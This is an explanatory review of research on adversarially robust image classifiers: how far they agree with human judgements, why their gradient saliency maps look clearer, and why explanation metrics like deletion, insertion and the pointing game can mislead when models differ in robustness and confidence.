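Attacks make small changes to photographs whose labels people already agree on. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched further from such photographs for images that people could classify but robust classifiers would label differently. They used ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the networks' robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

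To make an image, the team chose two of the classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates realistic-looking pictures, until each classifier gave high probability to its own target. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't hinder it. Six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes gave 336 combinations. For each combination, the team ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images on which the classifiers disagreed most, for a total of 1,008 images.

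Sixty people took part online. Each saw 168 of the images and, for each one, chose between the two target labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every image received ten judgements.

| Who judged the images | Which images | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Those built to expose them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four classifiers | Those built from the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
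| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Other people | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

Guessing between the two labels would match a person's choice 50% of the time. The majority answer of the other nine viewers matched it about 86% of the time, so people's answers weren't random. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the four classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The results were similar when people said they were certain.

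On a second measure, which also accounted for how confident the classifiers and the people were, agreement was weak for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L and not significant for the other two.

### What such selected images can show

The near-chance result is partly guaranteed by how the images were selected. Each image was chosen because two classifiers gave it opposite labels, so a person who picks either label agrees with exactly one of them. Average agreement across the four classifiers therefore has to be 50%, which it is. Even two classifiers that matched people on 99% of ordinary photographs would average 50% on images chosen this way.

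The selection didn't determine how that agreement would be divided. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier agreed with them on 85.5% to 87.9% of the images built to reveal its disagreements with people. In the real experiment, no classifier's agreement with people came close to that level. The search could find clear disagreements with people for all four classifiers, and none was reliably closer to human judgement than the others.

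The 17 additional classifiers provide better evidence of a general gap, because the team didn't use them to make or choose the images. Their average agreement with people was 14 points lower than people's agreement with one another (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0 points). But the images were still selected for disagreement between two strong classifiers, and similar classifiers may find them difficult for the same reasons. Nobody searched for images that would divide people, and such a search could have lowered human agreement as well.

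ImageNet-A, an older test set made up of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, shows how selecting images can distort a comparison. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Similarly, the 67.3% agreement was measured on images chosen for disagreement, so it doesn't mean that robust classifiers differ from people on a third of ordinary photographs.

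The results are also consistent with the classifiers' robust accuracies, because adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only near natural training images, and these generated pictures can be far from those images.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between the 17 classifiers' agreement with people and their accuracy under a PGD attack. With only 17 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate link. All 17 were also robust classifiers designed for the same threat model.

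The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings classifiers' judgements closer to people's. An earlier experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs, described by Reznik and colleagues, suggests that it does. When ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

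## Why might a more robust classifier give clearer explanations?

The gradient of a class score with respect to an image can be displayed as a simple attribution map. For a network with ordinary training, this map usually looks like scattered noise. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) credits Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with showing in 2018 that penalising large input gradients made networks both harder to attack and easier to interpret. Dimitris Tsipras and others then noticed that the maps of adversarially trained networks contain recognisable structures from the image, such as the outline of a dog. They called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness, because adversarial training includes no requirement that gradients be readable.

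### Clear maps and faithful maps

A gradient correctly describes how a network responds to very small changes in its input. If an ordinary network's map is noisy, the network responds to scattered pixels, and a clean outline of the dog would misrepresent it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) gives the example of Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, which produce sharp maps by modifying the gradient calculation. Later work proved that these methods partly reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's decision. A sharp map can therefore result from the explanation method and reveal little about the model.

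Comparing plain gradients from two networks avoids that problem, since only the network differs. But even a clear gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image. The gradient may be near zero at the pixels of a dog's ear even though covering the whole ear would change the label.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the clearer maps also pick out more useful pixels. They used maps to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, replaced between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked pixels with a constant, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. In a second test, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead. Relative to a random ranking, maps from networks trained against stronger attacks generally did better in both tests, except for the plain loss gradient of ℓ2-trained networks in the second. This is some evidence that the clearer maps do pick out more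 useful pixels. However, the tests show which pixels a new network can learn from, and the original network may have used others. The networks with the best maps also tended to have the lowest clean accuracy.

Researchers call the clearer gradients "perceptually aligned", but they use the term for different things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish maps that highlight the relevant parts of an image, the ability to draw a picture of a class by following the gradient for many steps, and the sharper maps from averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

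### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier, for which the link is exact. Its score is the weighted sum w·x, and the sign of the score decides the answer. As before, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights:

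|w·x| / ‖w‖.

For a linear classifier with score w·x, the gradient with respect to x is w. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image x and its saliency map as |x·g| / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. Substituting w for g gives |x·w| / ‖w‖, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary, so robustness and alignment are equal.

With w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 2), w·x is 11 and ‖w‖ is 5, so both quantities are 11/5 = 2.2. The angle between the image and the gradient is about 10 degrees. For the weights (4, −3), which have the same length, the angle is about 80 degrees and both fall to 0.4.

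The equality fails once the classifier adds a constant b, called a bias, to the score. The distance becomes |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, but the gradient stays the same.

| Weights | Bias | Distance to the boundary | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| (3, 4) | −10 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The last two classifiers have identical maps, yet one is 16 times as robust as the other on this image. Etmann and colleagues prove that the distance is at most the alignment plus |b| / ‖w‖, so high robustness requires high alignment when the bias is small. However, a well-aligned classifier may have almost no robustness.

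Alignment also depends on how the computer stores the image, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a developer subtracts 1 from every value, so that (1, 2) becomes (0, 1), and adds a bias of 7 to keep the answers the same. The distance to the boundary is still 2.2, but the alignment drops to 0.8.

A linear classifier is also a poor model of the effect people noticed. Its gradient is w for every image, so its map can resemble a typical member of a class but can't follow the outline of a particular dog. Following that outline requires a network whose gradient varies from image to image.

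### Where nonlinear networks weaken the link

Part of the argument extends to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In most such networks without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every score. When this holds, Etmann and colleagues prove that an estimate of the distance to the boundary, which treats the scores as locally linear, equals an alignment. This alignment uses the gradient of the difference between the top score and that of the nearest rival class, whereas attribution maps usually show the gradient of the top score alone. This mismatch and the biases in real networks both add error terms to the bound.

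To see how much the error terms matter, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times, varying the strength of a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

The results for individual images supported the theory less strongly. Images farther from the boundary had clearly better-aligned maps within an MNIST network, but there was no visible correlation between distance and alignment within an ImageNet network. On ImageNet, x·g was also negative about as often as it was positive, so the median alignment rose because the values spread more widely in both directions, not because gradients generally pointed towards the image. A robust ImageNet network may have better-aligned maps on average, but the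 robustness of its prediction on one photograph is a poor guide to how well aligned the map for that photograph is.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how linear the networks are. On ImageNet, the alignment term made up less than 55% of the bound for the least robust network and almost 85% for the most robust one. They conjecture that the penalty made these networks behave more like the linear example, which would both raise the alignment and strengthen the link. On MNIST, the networks started out nearly linear and became less so under strong penalties, at about the point where alignment levelled off. All these networks used the gradient penalty, so the experiments don't test adversarial training directly.

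### Smoothed networks

The effect doesn't seem to be peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in a ResNet-50 with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over noisy copies of the image. They repeatedly changed an ImageNet photograph to raise the score of another class, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40, which is enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 image by about 26 levels out of 255. The result took on features of the target class with the smoothed network, as it does with an adversarially trained one, but looked like a grainy version of the original with an ordinary network.

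At high noise levels, where smoothed networks are more robust but less accurate, the search tended to produce a single example of the class, while at low levels it scattered features across the picture. Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures from random starting points. Some of these lacked overall coherence, such as one of a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

These results make it unlikely that only adversarial training produces the effect, but the evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye.

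### Robustness to unrealistic changes

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A change along the surface gives another realistic image, such as the same dog with its head turned, while a change off the surface gives an image no camera would normally record. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a model's gradients look meaningful when the model is much less sensitive to changes off the surface than along it.

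They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of the average squared change in the output that comes from the off-surface part of the noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. Suppose the surface runs along the first of two axes and the gradient is (3, 1). The gradient's squared length is 10, of which 1 points off the surface, so the share is 0.1. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, its off-surface part also causes a tenth of the average squared change in the output.

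The theorem states one property in two ways, so it doesn't explain why robust training would produce that property. Srinivas and colleagues offer an informal argument for why it would. A gradient penalty applies equally in all directions, but the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs. It can lose its sensitivity off the surface without becoming less accurate, so training removes that sensitivity first.

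Their experiments fit this argument. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods, including gradient penalties, smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, and increased the strength of each. At first, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it hardly changed. With much stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and so did accuracy.

To measure how natural a gradient looks, they compared it with the output of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise and so indicates how to make an image more realistic. The similarity, measured with LPIPS, increased with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level, then decreased. Very robust networks trained on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline. Of two networks beyond the peak, the more robust one would therefore have less natural gradients, which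 contradicts the simple claim that more robust networks have more natural gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish the signal, the part of an image that carries information about its class, from the distractor, the part that doesn't. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier contain only signal. As a check, they added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

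Applying this idea to photographs is harder. In a collection with many varied classes, the background may help to identify the class, so even an ideal classifier's map could highlight the sea around a ship. The diffusion model is also an imperfect standard, because it has to describe the background as well as the object. A gradient that resembles its output looks natural but may still include distractors. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy is approximate and that they have not rigorously proved that robust training reduces off-surface sensitivity first.

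### Sparse maps and the choice of norm

Some maps look clear because they are sparse: a few pixels have large values and most are close to zero. Lunk and colleagues explain this sparsity by the norm used in adversarial training. Where a network's score is roughly linear, its gradient acts like the weights of a linear classifier.

In the earlier comparison of linear classifiers, the classifier with one weight of 1 and the classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 were equally robust under ℓ2, but the first was ten times as robust under ℓ∞. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours a sparse gradient, while training against ℓ2 attacks does not.

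Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the training set and the network grow and the budget shrinks, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible classification loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, this one minimises a combination of the average absolute sum of the gradient and a measure of complexity. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain losses. It also requires a complexity penalty that shrinks at the same rate as the budget.

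Experiments on deeper networks agree with the prediction. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, gradients were sparser when the ℓ∞ training budget was larger. Even a small budget made gradients noticeably sparser while hardly affecting clean accuracy.

One of their two measures of sparsity counts the gradient values below a fixed threshold. It can rise just because the whole gradient shrinks, even though the map would look the same once rescaled for display. The other, Hoyer sparsity, isn't affected by such shrinking because it depends only on the ratio of the sum of the gradient's absolute values to its Euclidean length. It is 1 for a gradient with a single non-zero value and 0 for one whose values all have the same size. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but ℓ2 adversarial training did not increase it.

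Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because ℓ2 training also produces gradients that people find clearer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 attacks, and only the second has gradients that follow the visible features of the image. Sparse maps may also have problems. On three small datasets, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under Gaussian noise, but describes them as sometimes brittle. Smoothing the network's internal values during adversarial training made the maps more coherent while keeping them sparse.

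### Training for aligned gradients

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without training the network on any perturbed images. For each training image and each class, they chose a target direction and added a penalty of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the network's gradient for that class and the target. The penalty ignores the gradient's size, so it does not directly reward shrinking gradients, which is already known to make networks more robust.

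The target directions came from several methods. The class-mean method uses the direction from the training image towards the average image of the class. The diffusion method takes the direction that would make a noisy image look more like that class and subtracts the direction that would make it look more like images in general. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

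| Network | Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| ViT | Ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| ViT | Class mean | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
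| ViT | Diffusion | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| ViT | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| ViT | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

The gains over ordinary training are large and also appeared on other datasets and network designs. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion method reached 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Adding the penalty to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78% under ℓ∞ attack and from 57.41% to 62.66% under ℓ2 attack.

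It is less certain that the networks became robust because their gradients looked meaningful. The class-mean target for an image x is r − x, where r is the average image of the class. This direction changes slowly and predictably as x changes, so a network whose gradients closely match it must have smooth scores around each image. This smoothness could make the network robust whether or not people find the direction meaningful. A test with equally smooth but meaningless targets would help separate the two explanations. The diffusion method may also pass on some of what the diffusion model has learned about images. The method raised the transformer's clean accuracy by five points, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to regularisation.

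Having more aligned gradients does not guarantee that a classifier is robust. Ganz and colleagues report that the transformer trained on class means had visibly more aligned gradients than an ordinary transformer, yet it classified only 0.17% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack. For the diffusion method, they found that a stronger penalty improved both alignment and robustness, but they judged alignment by looking at pictures, so their results do not quantify the relationship.

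### Are clear gradients evidence of robustness?

Clear gradients are weak evidence that a particular model is robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget have perceptually aligned gradients and nearly normal clean accuracy but are not highly robust. The failed RobustBench defence that trained its gradients to resemble real images had an accuracy of only 0.26% under AutoAttack. Meaningful-looking attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere also made it seem more robust than it was.

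The small-budget networks may suit anyone who mainly wants readable maps, since they lose little accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* reports that they also helped locate objects in images without training on the objects' positions. But someone who inspects maps to decide whether a model is safe from attack could easily accept a vulnerable one.

### Transformers and larger models

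Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and much of it comes from small pictures. Even the 2026 experiments by Lunk and colleagues used convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Ganz and colleagues' study included a vision transformer, but it was trained only on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training worked poorly on it, reducing clean accuracy by 8 to 18 points. We can therefore infer little from its results about large transformers trained on web images.

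*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the link between robustness and clearer explanations to search for realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer. It guides the search with adversarially trained ImageNet networks because their gradients tend to follow realistic images. Such methods depend on the link holding for the network they use, so a developer who switches to a large transformer would need to check it again.

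### Competing explanations

Many researchers believe that robust networks rely on features that people also recognise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* argues that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, which should bring it closer to human vision. It notes that attacks on robust networks often add visible features of the wrong class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks add what looks like noise. If this account is right, robust networks should also make more human-like judgements. The gap that Reznik and colleagues found between robust classifiers and people is some evidence against it, although a network can move closer to human vision and still be far from it.

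A simpler possibility is that robust training makes the scores smoother. An ordinary network's gradient can change sharply between neighbouring points, so a map drawn at one point may be very irregular. Etmann and colleagues note that averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image gives a more meaningful picture even for an ordinary network. Averaging doesn't change the network's parameters, so at least some of the relevant structure must already have been there. The smoothness explanation also fits the results for smoothed networks and gradient penalties, and doesn't require the network to have learned new features. However, smoothness alone doesn't explain why ℓ∞ training produces sparser maps than ℓ2 training. The choice of norm explains that difference better.

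Explanations may also look clearer because the network is less sensitive to fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* found that both adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise made networks less sensitive to high-frequency changes. A gradient measures sensitivity, so these networks' gradient maps should vary less from pixel to pixel. Much of what people see as noise would then disappear, even if the network relied on the same objects and backgrounds as before.

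These accounts can all be partly true, because a network that ignores fine detail will often also be smoother and rely more on large shapes. One way to tell them apart would be to filter the fine detail out of an ordinary network's map and compare the result with a robust network's map. If the two looked similar, reduced sensitivity to detail would explain most of the difference between the original maps. If the robust network's map still followed the object more closely, the two networks would probably be relying on different parts of the image.

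## Why are explanation scores hard to compare between models that differ in robustness?

Much of the evidence that robust classifiers have clearer attribution maps comes from researchers judging the maps by eye. Scores would allow larger and less subjective comparisons, but nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. Each score therefore uses a substitute for correctness, such as whether the map highlights the object or whether the classifier's confidence falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. Adversarial training can change these scores without making the maps better or worse.

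### Five scores and their assumptions

| Score | How it works | Better value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object | Higher | The evidence for the label is on the object |
| Localization | Share of images where a box made from the map overlaps the human box well enough | Higher | The evidence also covers most of the object |
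| Deletion | Area under the confidence curve as the highest-scoring pixels disappear | Lower | Pixels act independently, and a grey pixel amounts to a missing one |
| Insertion | Area under the confidence curve as the highest-scoring pixels appear on a blank image | Higher | The same as for Deletion |
| Maximum sensitivity | Largest change in the map under small changes to the image | Lower | Similar images should have similar explanations |

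To score localization, a program draws a box around the map's values that exceed a threshold. The map passes if the overlap between this box and the object's labeled box is more than half the area the two boxes cover together. Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels. If the map's box is 25 pixels too far left, the ratio is 7,500/12,500, or 0.6, and the map passes. If it is 40 pixels too far left, the ratio is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and the map fails.

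The pointing game and localization measure how well a map agrees with people about where the object is. A faithful map may score poorly on both if it highlights relevant background, such as the sea around a ship. A network with better localization may therefore have more faithful maps, or it may rely more on the object.

Large objects also make the pointing game easy. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks. The object's bounding box covered 59% of the image on average, so a random pixel would land in it 59% of the time. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's late layers, scored a perfect 1.00 on the transformer Swin-B. But only 51% of the map's weight fell within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. A smooth blob in the middle of the image can score very well in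 the pointing game regardless of what the network relied on.

Maximum sensitivity is the largest value of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ over images x′ close to x, where g(x) is the attribution map. A map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score of zero. Testers usually try only a few values of x′ (three per image in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark), so they can miss the largest change, just as a weak attack can miss an adversarial example.

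### Twelve networks compared in 2022

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) calculated the other four scores for 12 ImageNet networks. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2). The other two were ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes clean and adversarial images.

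They used nine attribution methods from three families:

- **Gradient-based methods** measure sensitivity to pixels. They include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, and SHAP, which estimates the effect of removing a pixel in many combinations with others.
- **CAM-based methods**, CAM and Grad-CAM, combine the channels of the last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap.
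- **Perturbation-based methods** hide or blur parts of the image and record how the output changes. They include RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation.

For the main comparison, Nourelahi and colleagues chose 2,000 images for each architecture that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained versions classified correctly. They left out images with several marked objects and images where the object's bounding box filled more than half the picture. The table shows the scores of six methods for the two versions of ResNet-50, with the ordinary version first.

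| Method | Pointing game | Localization | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64.50% → 86.15% | 36.45% → 54.05% | 0.125 → 0.078 | 0.585 → 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30% → 86.65% | 40.55% → 51.35% | 0.086 → 0.045 | 0.630 → 0.530 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.95% → 91.95% | 66.10% → 67.15% | 0.115 → 0.056 | 0.800 → 0.466 |
| RISE | 93.20% → 92.05% | 52.60% → 65.75% | 0.108 → 0.050 | 0.819 → 0.469 |
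| LIME | 81.05% → 78.80% | 45.50% → 46.95% | 0.108 → 0.042 | 0.803 → 0.471 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70% → 63.95% | 33.45% → 30.85% | 0.125 → 0.087 | 0.738 → 0.517 |

Across the five architectures, the adversarially trained networks scored significantly higher in the pointing game and localization only with gradient-based maps. There were exceptions even among these maps. The AlexNet with adversarial training had lower localization scores than the one without it for Integrated Gradients (36.70% versus 43.90%) and SHAP (32.85% versus 39.95%).

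Perturbation-based maps showed no significant difference overall, but individual methods changed in opposite directions. RISE localized better on the adversarially trained version of all five architectures, by between 4 and 18 points, while Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation localized worse on all five. The RISE result may be partly due to its settings. RISE covers the image with random grids of hidden cells, and Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the grid separately for each network, which gave a grid size of 3 or 4 for the adversarially trained networks and 6 or 7 for the ordinary ones. A smaller grid size means larger cells, which produce smoother maps, and these may fit a box better whatever the network.

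The comparison also includes only five pairs of networks. The reported p-value for gradient-based maps is below 0.003, but if each pair counts as one observation, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/16 even with improvements in all five pairs.

Deletion and Insertion disagreed in all 43 combinations of architecture and method, with the adversarially trained network always doing better on Deletion and worse on Insertion. The nine methods produce very different maps, so this consistent pattern suggests a cause outside the maps.

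### How confidence changes Deletion and Insertion

Nourelahi and colleagues attributed the pattern to differences in confidence. On images that both versions classified correctly, average confidence was between 0.78 and 0.90 for the ordinary networks and between 0.41 and 0.66 for the adversarially trained ones. Deletion and Insertion both measure the area under a confidence curve, and this area tends to be smaller for a less confident network. A smaller area is a better score on Deletion but a worse one on Insertion.

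A two-class example shows that confidence alone can produce this effect. The margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's, so softmax gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). Removing the pixels in the map's order lowers the first model's margin from 4 to 2 and then to 0. A second model's scores are half the first model's. The area comes from joining the three points with straight lines.

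| Model | All pixels | Half removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins 4, 2, 0 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 0.81 |
| Margins 2, 1, 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 0.71 |

Halving the scores improves Deletion from 0.81 to 0.71. If restoring pixels to a blank image produces the same margins in reverse order, Insertion also falls from 0.81 to 0.71, which is worse. Yet the two models give the same label to every image, rank the pixels in the same order and have the same minimal adversarial distances, so neither their explanations nor their robustness differ in any way that should matter.

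The real networks fit this account. The correlation between confidence and Deletion score was 0.88 for network averages and 0.78 for individual images. For one picture of a pay phone, the ordinary and adversarially trained GoogLeNets had similar-looking CAM maps, but Deletion favoured the adversarially trained network and Insertion favoured the ordinary one. Adversarially trained AlexNet had the best average Deletion score of all 12 networks and the worst average on the other three measures. These correlations are a good reason to follow Nourelahi and colleagues' advice not to use Deletion or Insertion to compare networks whose confidence differs greatly. They don't prove that confidence explains every difference, since adversarial training changes both the confidence and the maps.

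Comparing each map with a random ranking on the same network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a random ranking gives the first model margins of 4, 3 and 0. The real map's area is then 0.036 smaller than the random ranking's. For the model with halved scores, the difference is 0.043, so its map still looks slightly better even though the two models' maps give the same ranking. Dividing each margin by its starting value would work in this example, because both models would go from 1 to 0.5 to 0. This is less reliable when the starting margin is close to zero or when the blank image favours one class.

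### Which ResNet-50 is the most robust?

Nourelahi and colleagues attacked all 12 networks with seven steps of PGD under an ℓ2 budget of 3. The next table compares their four ResNet-50 networks. The two AdvProp versions differ in the number of attack steps used to make each adversarial training image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Pointing game, gradient | Localization, gradient |
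|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 0.35% | 64.50% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial | 56.25% | 36.11% | 86.15% | 54.05% |
| AdvProp, one step | 77.31% | 69.02% | 75.60% | 48.90% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 77.01% | 73.55% | 73.15% | 44.90% |

The AdvProp networks are by far the most robust as measured by accuracy under attack, but their gradient maps locate objects less well than those of the adversarially trained network. The rank correlation between robustness and either localization measure is only 0.2. If both AdvProp networks ranked between the other two in robustness under a stronger attack, the correlation would rise to 0.8 or 1.0, depending on which AdvProp network ranked higher. The same maps could therefore support either a weak or a strong link between robustness and explanation scores, depending on the attack used to measure robustness.

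It is not known whether stronger attacks would keep the order. The attack took seven steps of length 0.5, so it could move at most 3.5, hardly more than the budget, and had little room to correct a poor starting direction. The five-step AdvProp network kept 96% of its correct answers under this attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 64%. That is a surprisingly large advantage for a network that had also trained on clean images. It gives reason to suspect that the AdvProp networks' robust accuracy is lower than measured, but only a better attack on them could show this.

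Nourelahi and colleagues call only the networks trained entirely on adversarial images "robust", even though the AdvProp networks scored higher under attack. Their main result is therefore about how adversarial training affects gradient maps, which can be studied without knowing how robust the AdvProp networks are. A claim that more robust networks have better maps would require a reliable ranking of all the networks by robustness.

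Averages over attribution methods can also mislead. The five-step AdvProp network averages 78.5% in the pointing game over eight methods, below the ordinary network's 80.1%. But it scores only 58.80% with Grad-CAM, compared with 91.10% with CAM. The two methods give almost identical results on most of the other networks that could use both, so an implementation problem seems likely. Using CAM in place of Grad-CAM raises the AdvProp network's average to 82.6%, above the ordinary network's, which stays at 80.1%.

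### Unfamiliar pictures and selected images

Deletion and Insertion test a network on pictures unlike those it trained on. If a photograph has thousands of scattered grey pixels, the network's confidence may fall because important evidence is missing or because the picture looks strange. The replacement colour can also carry meaning. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) avoided using black for missing information in skin photographs because black is strongly associated with melanoma.

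Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, so scattered grey pixels may disturb them less than they disturb ordinary networks. Confidence would then fall faster in the ordinary network, improving its Deletion score for reasons unrelated to its map. This would work against the effect of confidence described above, and the final score wouldn't show how much each effect contributed.

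One remedy is to train new networks on images with the pixels already removed, as in Kim and colleagues' test of gradient maps. The new networks are familiar with such images, but testing them no longer measures the original network. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. If a map covers exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise as a bird.

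The comparison can also depend on the choice of test images. When a network is wrong, a map for the correct label explains an answer the network didn't give, while a map for its actual answer may rightly highlight something else. Nourelahi and colleagues avoided this problem by using images that both versions classified correctly, but they also tested 2,000 images chosen regardless of whether they were classified correctly. For ResNet-50, the gap between the versions differed considerably between the two sets of images.

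| Method, pointing game | Both correct: ordinary | Both correct: adversarial | Random images: ordinary | Random images: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 64.50% | 86.15% | 64.75% | 81.80% |
| RISE | 93.20% | 92.05% | 89.60% | 82.05% |
| LIME | 81.05% | 78.80% | 73.45% | 64.70% |

Ordinary networks clearly scored better than adversarially trained ones with perturbation-based maps on the random images, but not on the images that both versions of a network classified correctly. Scores on the random images depend on the accuracy of the networks as well as the quality of the maps, while the jointly correct images are mostly easy ones, especially when one network is weak. Adversarially trained AlexNet classifies only about 40% of ImageNet correctly, so its comparison leaves out at least about 60% of the images. Each architecture also had its own set of jointly correct images, so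 a comparison of AlexNet with DenseNet on these images uses a different set for each.

Selecting images by confidence can narrow the sample further. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) discuss an earlier study that tried to reduce differences in calibration by using only the 250 images that each model classified correctly with the most confidence. They point out that these images may not represent the rest.

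### Stable maps and stable predictions

An explanation map may change because the network's answer changes. If a slight perturbation makes an ordinary network change its label from "dog" to "cat", the map should change too, so even a perfectly faithful explanation method gets a poor stability score. The map is less likely to change for an adversarially trained network that keeps the label "dog". Some versions of the score count only nearby images with the same label, but the network's confidence, and the evidence behind it, can still shift.

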